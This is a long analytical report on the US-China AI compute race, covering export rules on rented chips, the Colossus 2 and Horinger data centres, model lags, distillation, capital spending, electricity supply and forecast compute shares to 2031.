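Politics around Nvidia could weaken enforcement too. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November after reports linked him to a former executive of Megaspeed. The Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, and BIS has since put it and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Nvidia's board brought Huang back within two weeks of his resignation, three days after President Trump publicly urged it to. IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that an independent committee is continuing its inquiry. In ChinaTalk's view, the episode leaves it uncertain whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. Congress is pushing for enforcement, with hearings and the release of the licensing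 data.

The exception for recommender systems may be the largest gap. DayOne earns 69% of its revenue from one company that runs a leading short-video platform, and ChinaTalk takes that company to be ByteDance. Recommending videos is the core of ByteDance's business, so it could plausibly classify much of its computing in Johor as recommendation work. An inspector would struggle to tell from outside whether a cluster was ranking videos during the day and training a language model at night. McGuire told ChinaTalk that a broad reading would make the exception an enormous loophole.

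The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there never leave the country. A Chinese company could therefore move its rentals from Johor to Virginia, though US officials could inspect the Virginia sites more easily. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the rule's treatment of US sites.

### How much the rule might slow China

ChinaTalk's headline estimate is that the rule gives the United States about six more months of lead in computing power. It measures the delay before Chinese companies reach a level of computing power they would otherwise have reached earlier, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Each additional tenth of China's rented computing power that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. A delay of six months therefore implies that the rule stops somewhat more than half of the renting. That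 share depends on how much of the renting the rule covers, how many applications BIS approves and how much gets around the controls:

share stopped = share covered × (1 − share approved) × (1 − share that leaks)

If the rule covers 95% of rented computing power, BIS approves a fifth of that, and a third of the rest gets through anyway, the rule stops about half of all rented computing power.

Rented chips provide a third of China's frontier-usable computing power. If China lost them all today, the rest would have to grow by half to make up the loss, which would take about six months at the 2.2-fold yearly growth of Chinese companies' own holdings. ChinaTalk's figures imply a delay of nearly a year if the rule stopped all renting, presumably because its model includes growth in rentals over the next two years. Before the rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis had forecast that Chinese hyperscalers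 would double their overseas leasing by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts.

The delay could also shrink. Chinese companies have three months to move work elsewhere, and those that lose their rentals will have more reason to buy smuggled chips or Huawei's. ChinaTalk expects the delay in models to be shorter than the delay in computing power, since Chinese developers can learn from existing American models. They will still need chips to run the models they train, and the limit is low enough to affect large inference services too.

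## Where the largest models are trained, and whether the compute gap shows in the models

The new limit on rented clusters will slow Chinese developers only if training a competitive model requires a large number of connected chips. The largest Chinese training sites are far smaller than the largest American ones, but the best Chinese models have recently trailed the best American ones by only four to nine months.

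### Colossus 2 and Horinger

SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the most powerful AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks, measured in H100 equivalents. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the few Chinese sites Epoch AI tracks. The table compares them using figures from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) and *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

| | Colossus 2 | Horinger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
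| Computing power (H100e) | 1,112,000 | 81,000 | 13.7 |
| Power for computing equipment (megawatts) | 946 | 170 | 5.6 |
| H100e per megawatt | 1,175 | 476 | 2.5 |
| Planned computing power (H100e) | 1,824,000 (early 2027) | 141,000 (early 2028) | 12.9 |

Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power but 18% of its electrical capacity, because its Ascend 910B and 910C chips do only two fifths as much arithmetic per megawatt. Epoch AI also estimates capital costs of $35.8 billion for Colossus 2 and $6.4 billion for Horinger, or about $38 million a megawatt at each. It seems to have used much the same rate for both sites, so the estimates are probably a poor guide to what Huawei's chips cost.

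Huawei doesn't publish such figures, so Epoch AI works them out largely from satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment around a building shows roughly how much power the chips inside can draw. Epoch AI then looks for signs that the building is running, such as spinning fans, which leave a coloured smear on the image because a satellite records different colours at slightly different instants. In March 2026, water vapour seemed to be rising from the cooling towers of one building at Horinger, while another still had a crane over it, so Epoch AI counted only the first. By August it had evidence of three working buildings.

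Turning power into computing power requires knowing or guessing which chips are inside. For a Horinger building due in early 2028, Epoch AI starts from a report that it can hold 100,000 accelerators. It assumes that these will be Ascend 950DTs, at about 0.5 H100e each, and that Huawei will fill 76% of the racks, the rate reported for the surrounding area:

100,000 × 0.76 × 0.5 ≈ 38,000 H100e

Colossus 2 is easier to estimate because SpaceX disclosed the site's chip numbers in its IPO filing. The filing listed 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, then 110,000 GB300s, then at least 220,000 more. At about 2.5 H100e each, they add up to the 1.1 million in the table. Epoch AI estimated the servers' power at about 830 megawatts and checked this against the capacity of the cooling equipment (about 850 megawatts) and the power supply (about 900).

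Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size in Horinger's figure would put the site between 5% and 10% of the size of Colossus 2. Ranked by power instead of arithmetic speed, Colossus 2 is second, behind the New Carlisle site of about 1,037 megawatts that Amazon built for Anthropic.

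### Why the chips have to be together

During training, each chip typically works on a different piece of text and calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers it learns, should change. The chips then combine their results, update the model and begin the next step. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip and the slowest connection between chips.

Suppose that two sites are training a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and have to exchange a two-byte number for each parameter at every step. That is 3.2 terabytes. A line between them that carries 100 gigabits a second would need:

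3.2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second ≈ 256 seconds

In a run of 100,000 steps, exchanging updates between sites would alone take nearly ten months. Developers can still train across several sites by leasing faster lines, compressing the updates or exchanging them less often. Inside one data centre, thousands of fast links carry the updates in parallel, so developers don't need these workarounds.

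Mixing chip brands causes a similar problem. Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Cambricon shipped about 142,000 AI chips in 2025, and several smaller Chinese companies have delivered tens of thousands between them. These chips and Huawei's use different software, number formats and communication systems, so developers can't easily combine them in one training cluster. The non-Huawei chips are still useful for small experiments and for running finished models, which frees Huawei's large Ascend clusters for training.

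At the 40% of peak speed that Pilz and colleagues assumed, a training run as large as Grok 4's would take about a week on all of Colossus 2 and about three months on all of Horinger. Horinger might well need six months because, according to Cunningham, the Ascend 910C lacks the 8-bit floating-point format in which DeepSeek trains its models, and the chip runs half as fast at 16 bits. A run need not use a whole site, and Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own laboratory all use Colossus 2. But even a third of Colossus 2 has more than four times the computing power of Horinger.

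The largest training runs will probably soon need more computing power than Horinger can supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, if past trends held, the largest run could use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents within two years. Horinger's planned capacity is about 6% of that.

### Training compute by country

Site capacity shows what a country could train, but to see what its developers have trained, researchers use Epoch AI's database of notable models, which estimates the total operations in each training run. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, adds up these estimates by year and country, dividing a model's operations equally between countries if it has developers in more than one. The United States and China now account for nearly all of the total.

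The split between the two countries is much less certain. The table lists some of the models in an Epoch AI dataset that runs to the end of 2025. Its last column is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many standard tests into one score.

| Model | Country | Release | Training operations | Epoch AI's confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
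| Grok 3 | United States | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 138.7 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 141.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States and United Kingdom | November 2025 | Unknown | | 154.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.1 |
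| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139.3 |

Among the seven models here with an estimate, the American ones account for 98% of the training compute. Without the two Grok models, the American share falls to 81%. Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese run in the table, used a thirty-third as much compute as Grok 4 but nearly a quarter as much as GPT-5. The highest-scoring model has no estimate, and neither do most recent Google and Anthropic models. Any national split therefore depends heavily on which companies have published enough for an estimate.

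Developers disclose little about the hardware they use for training. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) searched the documentation of the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. For more than 40%, they found no indication of which chips were used for training. Zhipu was the only leading Chinese laboratory whose documentation recorded training on Huawei's chips, though press reports name others.

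When a developer does publish a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, outsiders can estimate the compute with a standard rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. LongCat 2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, activates about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time, and Meituan says it trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens. Cunningham's estimate for the training run is therefore about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used to train Kimi K3, but training on the same amount would have taken a little over twice as many operations. Both runs would be well under a tenth the size of Grok 4's, although the two models came out about a year later.

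### How far behind the Chinese models are

Chinese models score far better than these estimates of compute would suggest. In the table, Kimi K2 Thinking scores well above Grok 3, which used more than 80 times as many operations. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

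The usual measure of the lag between Chinese and US models is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, scored 145.1 in November 2025, and OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, so the lag was about seven months. The lag grows every day until the next good Chinese model comes out and then drops suddenly, so a single reading can mislead.

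More recent estimates are mostly shorter than seven months. NDTV reports an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives one from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
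| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Models anyone can download and the best closed models | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Downloadable Chinese models and the best closed models | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Downloadable and closed models, by the length of task they can complete | 4.4 months |

These comparisons overlap but are not identical, because a few downloadable models are American and some Chinese models are closed. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy.

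The gap seems to have widened since then. In July, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, Bloomberg's research arm found that the performance gap had shrunk over the previous year from 10–15% to 6%. At the start of September, the best downloadable model was three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* later put the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65 points and the leading Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. The index changed its tests between the two readings, which accounts for some of the wider gap. The article suggests that the lag could reach nine months.

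All these figures probably understate the American lead somewhat, because they date each model by its public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. The article therefore adds two months to the American lead.

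### From 13 months to six and a half

The Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American laboratories' advantage in compute should put them about 13 months ahead of the Chinese ones, given how capabilities have historically risen with compute. The estimate is based, as ChinaTalk relays it, on the American laboratories being able to use about 16 times as much compute. This ratio compares total compute, including what the laboratories rent, not the size of their training runs. It also differs from the national ratio of about seven to one because it covers only the laboratories.

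The relationship is easier to see as a formula. If both sides' effective compute, meaning hardware multiplied by gains from better methods, grows by a factor *g* each year and the leader has *R* times as much, then:

lag in years = ln *R* ÷ ln *g*

A 16-fold compute advantage and a 13-month lag imply that *g*, the yearly growth factor in effective compute, is about 13. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so better methods would have to contribute another factor of 2.6, which seems plausible. At that rate, each doubling of the advantage adds only three and a quarter months to the lead. If Chinese laboratories lost a third of their compute, the ratio would rise from 16 to 24 and the expected lag from 13 months to 15. A very large hardware gap can therefore look modest when measured in time, even if Chinese developers do nothing to offset it.

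The observed lag is about six and a half months, so something gives Chinese laboratories the equivalent of four times as many chips (two doublings). Rented Western chips can't explain this, because the 16-fold figure already includes them. Without rentals, the lag to explain would be longer.

Better algorithms are a more promising candidate. Chan described Chinese designs that reduce the computation needed for attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the ones before it. DeepSeek's version relates each word to only some of the earlier ones, and Z.ai (the international name of Zhipu) and other Chinese laboratories have adopted it. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that an innovation narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Chinese laboratories publish much of their work, so American ones can use it too. American laboratories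 can also run more experiments and pay junior researchers roughly twice as much. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect laboratories with less compute to discover new methods faster.

Copying ideas favours the follower more, because a laboratory that knows something works can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several competitors produced their own within months, some with several times less compute. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. According to ChinaTalk, followers can also buy specialised training data a few months later at a fraction of the original price. But copying still takes time, and Epoch AI finds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final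 training runs.

That leaves distillation, which Toner (2026) defined for a Senate committee as prompting one model to produce outputs that become training data for another. It saves the most compute when the original skill took a lot of compute to teach. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now use more than half their compute on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and learns from its successes, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A competitor that trains on the resulting answers avoids much of that trial and error. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

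Chinese companies have collected such outputs on a large scale. Toner cited Anthropic's finding that three of these companies used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Hindustan Times reports a later count of more than 180 million messages in five months, involving five companies. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, whereas about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1.

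How much capability that transfers is harder to measure. When DeepSeek distilled R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, into smaller Qwen models from Alibaba, narrow skills survived better than broad ones. Epoch AI reports these results:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (school mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
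| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. The Institute for Progress's factor of four is consistent with that, but the two estimates are not fully independent because both rely at least partly on experiments with R1. The researcher Saif Khan estimates that the lag could almost double without distillation.

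Some people in the field think this gives distillation too much credit. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that training on frontier models' outputs is an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has forbidden its AI division to distil other companies' models. According to Chinese press reports cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one reason is that he believes copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance take the lead.

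American companies may have begun to test how much Chinese models depend on distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If distillation puts Chinese models six and a half months ahead of where they would otherwise be, they should fall noticeably further behind over the next year. But the restrictions on rented chips took effect around the same time, so it will be hard to tell which caused any slowdown. ChinaTalk also points out that a coding model's actions, such as editing files and running tests, remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden, and about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic first disclosed involved such work.

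### DeepSeek's $6 million, and the hardware behind V4

DeepSeek did more than any other laboratory to shake the belief in the importance of compute. In January 2025, it released R1 and seemed to have matched the best American models for about $6 million. According to 80,000 Hours, American companies were then spending tens of millions on their models, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

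The $6 million refers to V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3, which works out to about $2.10 per GPU-hour, a rental price. The figure therefore covers only the chip time of the final training run, and leaves out salaries, data, the cost of buying a cluster, and earlier experiments. Cunningham thinks a final run may use a fifth or less of a model programme's compute. If that was true of V3, the chip time for the whole programme cost at least $30 million.

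Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations and that R1's extra training raised the total by about 18%, to 4.0 × 10²⁴. Its very rough guess for OpenAI's o1 is ten times R1's total. If that is right, DeepSeek was much more efficient in the final run, but it also had OpenAI's result to aim at.

DeepSeek trained V3 entirely on Nvidia chips. The hardware behind V4, which came out as a preview in April 2026, is less clear. Huawei said its Ascend 950 systems would support the model, and Reuters reported that Ascends had done some of the training. Huawei did not specify which stage of training its chips had handled. Pre-training, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens, is the most demanding on hardware. According to Ríos and colleagues, DeepSeek didn't specify the stage in its published documentation either.

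According to a leaked transcript of a July meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he thought equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If they are Ascend 950s, they amount to about 8,000 H100e, less than 1% of Colossus 2's capacity. Cunningham calculates that such a fleet could plausibly handle DeepSeek's present users and much of its later-stage training, where the model mostly generates and checks answers. This does not establish that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips, and the company still seems to keep its Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

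LongCat is better evidence that Chinese chips can handle pre-training. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 domestic chips without returning to an earlier saved version. The chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, so Cunningham infers that they were probably Ascend 910Bs or similar chips, and that the run took about 33 days. Nobody outside Meituan can check the claim. The model performs about as well as the smaller American models.

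Cunningham estimates that one of Nvidia's GB300s matches three to five Ascends when running models and eight to ten when training them. On the same assumptions, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days (range 33 to 146) for a training run the size of Kimi K3's, while the same number of GB300s could theoretically finish it in about five days.

### What compute still decides

A forecaster estimating the year in which AI will be able to do something can still reasonably treat models from different countries as sharing one frontier. Looking at China instead of the United States would change the date by months. The approximation may even hold for parts of Europe. Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, close to what Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored the previous October. But Mistral's score has a wide margin of error, and most economies have no developer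 near that level.

Chinese laboratories also depend on American companies. They learn from the models those companies sell to the public, and many still train on American chips. If American companies kept their best models to themselves, the models on sale in the two countries might become closer in ability while the gap between the countries' best models grew.

Compute has a more direct effect on how many people can use a model. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends, allowing for downtime and uneven demand, could process 11–17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran V4 Flash, the smaller version, but only 3.1–4.8 trillion if they ran V4 Pro. Demand is probably between 3 and 10 trillion, so DeepSeek can serve everyone with the smaller model but perhaps only some users with the better one. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* similarly argues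 that V4's low price matters little if DeepSeek lacks the chips to serve many customers.

People who download a model need their own computing power to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended configuration for it uses 64 or more AI chips. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below. These gaps are larger than the four-month lag would suggest. A university in a country with little compute can download a near-frontier model but be unable to run it for its students.

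The number of experiments a laboratory can run also depends on compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. This gap probably matters less while Chinese laboratories can copy American results, and so learn which experiments to skip, than it would if one of them tried to take the lead. Epoch AI expects the advantage of having more compute to grow as laboratories use their own models for research, because a laboratory with more chips can run more of those models.

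## Spending, electricity and the shares expected by 2030

Even with better chip factories, China could fall behind if its companies could not pay for the chips or power them. It currently has much less money to spend on this than the United States, but it is adding far more electricity supply.

### What each country's companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026 on buildings, servers, chips and other lasting assets, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

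The American research firm Rhodium Group estimates in *Examining China's AI Financing* that Chinese companies will spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure this year, 17% of the roughly $800 billion it gives for American data-centre investment. The Chinese total covers cloud companies, telecoms operators, Huawei, AI laboratories and independent data-centre firms. It apparently includes ByteDance, whose increased budget contributes most to this year's growth.

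Chinese spending is growing faster, at 103% this year. The Chinese financial site JRJ reports an estimate from the investment bank Jefferies that the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft spent 76% more over the past four quarters than over the four before. If both rates held, the Chinese total would match the American one after:

ln(800 ÷ 139) ÷ ln(2.03 ÷ 1.76) ≈ 12 years

The answer depends heavily on the growth rates. The 2027 row uses Rhodium Group's forecast of $193 billion for China and two American forecasts. Bank of America expects the hyperscalers to spend up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, and Colette Kress of Nvidia expects about $1.3 trillion, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, an article on a German investors' site.

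| Growth rates used | China | United States | Time to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year's for China, past four quarters for the US | 103% | 76% | 12 years |
| This year's for China, third quarter for the US | 103% | 84% | 18 years |
| Past four quarters (Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu for China) | 30% | 76% | never |
| Forecasts for 2027 | 39% | 45–63% | never |

The first two rows are not realistic. Doubling every year would take Chinese AI spending to $4.8 trillion in five years, a quarter of China's present economic output. The 103% growth is also partly a rebound from 2025, when Chinese spending grew by only 33% and Tencent in particular could not get enough chips. City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* reports that Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025.

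The American company SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. That is more than the forecast for all of China. SpaceX may not manage to raise or spend that much, since its figure for 2026 is $88 billion.

Chinese companies also get less computing power per dollar if they have to buy domestic chips. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, at which the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing power per dollar. If both countries spent the same share of their budgets on chips and China bought only Ascends, a Chinese budget 17% the size of the American one would buy about 5% as much computing power. The two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so for some inference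 work the figure would stay near 17%.

### Who can keep paying

Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium Group report, thinks finance will probably limit China more than chips do in the long run, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). The same article reports that revenue from Chinese AI laboratories covers less than 8% of this year's spending. "We simply can't afford to train the largest models," DeepSeek's founder said, according to Stan's *China's AI financing gap* (2026).

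In the United States, as in China, revenue from AI models is small compared with investment in data centres. Chinese models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the combined revenue OpenAI and Anthropic report. The two American companies therefore bring in about $107 billion, equal to 13% of American data-centre investment. In both countries, other businesses and outside investors pay for most of the construction.

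Free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, has fallen sharply in both China and the United States. Rhodium Group found that the combined total for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu went from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. For the five American hyperscalers, it fell from $191 billion to $14 billion. The American companies made up for the drop by borrowing a net $163 billion in those six months, mostly through long-term bonds. Chinese companies rely on bank loans and on selling shares, which makes them more exposed to the stock market. Shares in the laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu have fallen to about a tenth of their peak, according to City News Service.

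Jefferies thinks American companies may run the greater risk. Most leading American models are closed, so their owners have to recover their spending by selling cloud services, whereas Tencent and Alibaba can also use AI to sell more advertising and goods. Rhodium Group points out that those businesses depend on Chinese household spending, which is slowing. Beijing could offer financial support, but Rhodium expects state money to go mainly to chipmaking.

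### New generating capacity

China added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, including 315 of solar and 119 of wind, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). The United States added 53 gigawatts, its largest total since 2002, and developers planned 86 for 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it, make up 28% of the planned 86 gigawatts.

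China's lead in new power capacity is shrinking but still large. Its total rose by about 270 gigawatts in ten months, from 3.89 terawatts at the end of 2025 (state broadcaster CGTN, 2026) to 4.16 terawatts at the end of October 2026 (WAM, *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts*, 2026). Solar accounts for much of the slowdown. pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026) reports 124 gigawatts of new solar for those months, and the year-on-year growth it gives implies about twice as much in the same months of 2025.

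Generating capacity overstates supply, because solar panels produce nothing at night. Chinese plants ran for the equivalent of 3,119 hours at full power in 2025, or 36% of the year. At that rate, the 543 gigawatts added would supply an average of about 190 gigawatts, and less in practice because so much of it is solar. Other users will take much of that power. bne IntelliNews' *China becomes first country to pass 4TW of power generation capacity* reports that the government wants electricity to supply 35% of the country's final energy use by 2030, up from 30% in 2025.

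AI is a very small part of China's power system. Europe 2031 puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and China's share at 11%. That is 3.3 gigawatts, or 0.6% of the power capacity China added in 2025.

The size of any electricity shortage for American data centres depends on which forecast of demand is right. Europe 2031 forecasts 370 gigawatts of AI data centres worldwide by 2031, a little under 70% of them American, which implies roughly 45 gigawatts of new American AI capacity a year. If solar panels average a quarter of their peak output and wind turbines a third, the power plants planned for 2026 will supply only about 20 gigawatts on average. The International Energy Agency forecasts that American data centres will use an extra 240 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, equivalent to a total of 27 gigawatts added over six years. The American grid could probably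 meet the agency's forecast but would fall far short of Europe 2031's, unless existing plants generated much more or developers built their own.

Data-centre developers have good reason to build their own power supply, since a year's delay costs them far more in lost rent than they spend on electricity in a year. Microsoft has already cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity, though Fitzgerald does not say whether they lacked power, chips or buildings.

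### Whether cheap power makes up for weak chips

Huawei's strategy relies partly on plentiful electricity to make up for inefficient chips. The power figures in the table come from *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Tom's Hardware). The H100e conversions follow *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
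|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100e) | 384 × 0.76 ≈ 292 | 72 × 2.5 = 180 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 |
| Kilowatts per H100e | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Kilowatt-hours per H100e per year | 16,800 | 7,100 |
| Yearly cost at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $1,340 | $560 |

Huawei's CloudMatrix uses 2.4 times as much electricity as the American system for the same arithmetic. Its owner would need to pay 58% less per kilowatt-hour to have the same electricity bill, or about 3.4 cents if the American system's owner pays 8. The disadvantage is smaller when a model's speed depends on memory. SemiAnalysis calculates that CloudMatrix uses 1.9 times as much power per unit of memory bandwidth.

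But electricity is a small part of the cost, so cheap power does not make up for the cost of weaker chips. At Epoch AI's prices, one H100e of computing power costs about $40,000 with Ascend 950DTs and $16,000 with B300s. A Chinese company using Ascend chips would pay about $40,000 even if its electricity were free, while an American company using B300s would pay about $19,000 for the chips and five years of electricity.

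China has enough electricity to run as many weaker chips as it can get. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. In CloudMatrix systems, the 910Cs would draw about 440 megawatts, compared with 200 for the Nvidia chips. China added about 440 megawatts of generating capacity every seven hours in 2025. The chips are much harder to get, since 300,000 is about 70% of all the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

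This advantage could run out if Nvidia's efficiency improves much faster than Huawei's. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. The gain in 8-bit arithmetic is probably smaller, because a Rubin chip is about 3.5 times as fast as a B200 and presumably needs at least as much power. Even a 3.5-fold gain would mean that Huawei's CloudMatrix used eight times as much electricity as Rubin for the same work. To match 45 gigawatts of American construction a year, China would then need more than 350 gigawatts of continuous supply for each year's new machines, nearly twice what its 2025 additions could provide. At the present gap of 2.4 times, it would need about 110 gigawatts. Huawei's newer chips should use less power than the 910C, but they would have to improve about as fast as Nvidia's to keep the electricity gap from growing.

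### Forecast shares for 2031

*Europe 2031* forecasts each region's share of the electrical power of AI data centres. In its forecast, China's share rises from about 11% to 15% by 2031. Europe's share rises from 5% to 8% in 2028, then falls back to slightly above 5%. The rest of the world reaches 11%, and the United States has the remainder.

Measuring by electrical power overstates China's share of computing capacity, as Europe 2031 acknowledges. The next table converts the 2031 shares into H100e, assuming that Chinese chips still use 2.4 times as much power for the same arithmetic. The same method converts China's present share by power, 11.5%, into 5%, matching the figure in Europe 2031. The parity ratios use shares of world output in 2025.

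| Region | Share by power | Share in H100e | Share of world output | Parity ratio (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 69% | 76% | 26% | 2.9 |
| China | 15% | 7% | 17% | 0.4 |
| Europe | 5% | 5% | 25% | 0.2 |
| Rest of the world | 11% | 12% | 32% | 0.4 |

If China's share of AI computing, measured by electrical power, rises four percentage points as forecast, its share measured by arithmetic operations rises only from 5% to 7%. If the efficiency gap widened to five times, its share of operations would instead fall to about 3%.

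The regional shares are based on different kinds of evidence. Europe's comes mostly from announced sites. China's starts from Epoch AI's data on chip owners and follows unpublished work by the AI Futures Project. In the rest of the world, announced sites of a gigawatt or more add up to 24 gigawatts, about 6% of the forecast total, so that region's 11% share depends on smaller sites and unannounced plans. The American share is the remainder, so errors in the other shares affect it too.

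China's 15% share would also require more chips than Huawei seems likely to make soon. Huawei's expected output in 2028 using only Chinese memory is too small to support even a 7% share of arithmetic, though its output in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 would probably be enough. If Huawei falls short, China would have to make up the difference with chips from other domestic designers, smuggling and imports.

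Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in the world's total AI compute will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because ASML can build only a limited number of EUV machines. It forecasts about 700 of them by then. If half their capacity went to AI chips, they could make enough chips for 390–430 gigawatts of AI compute between 2026 and 2031, slightly more than the forecast requires.

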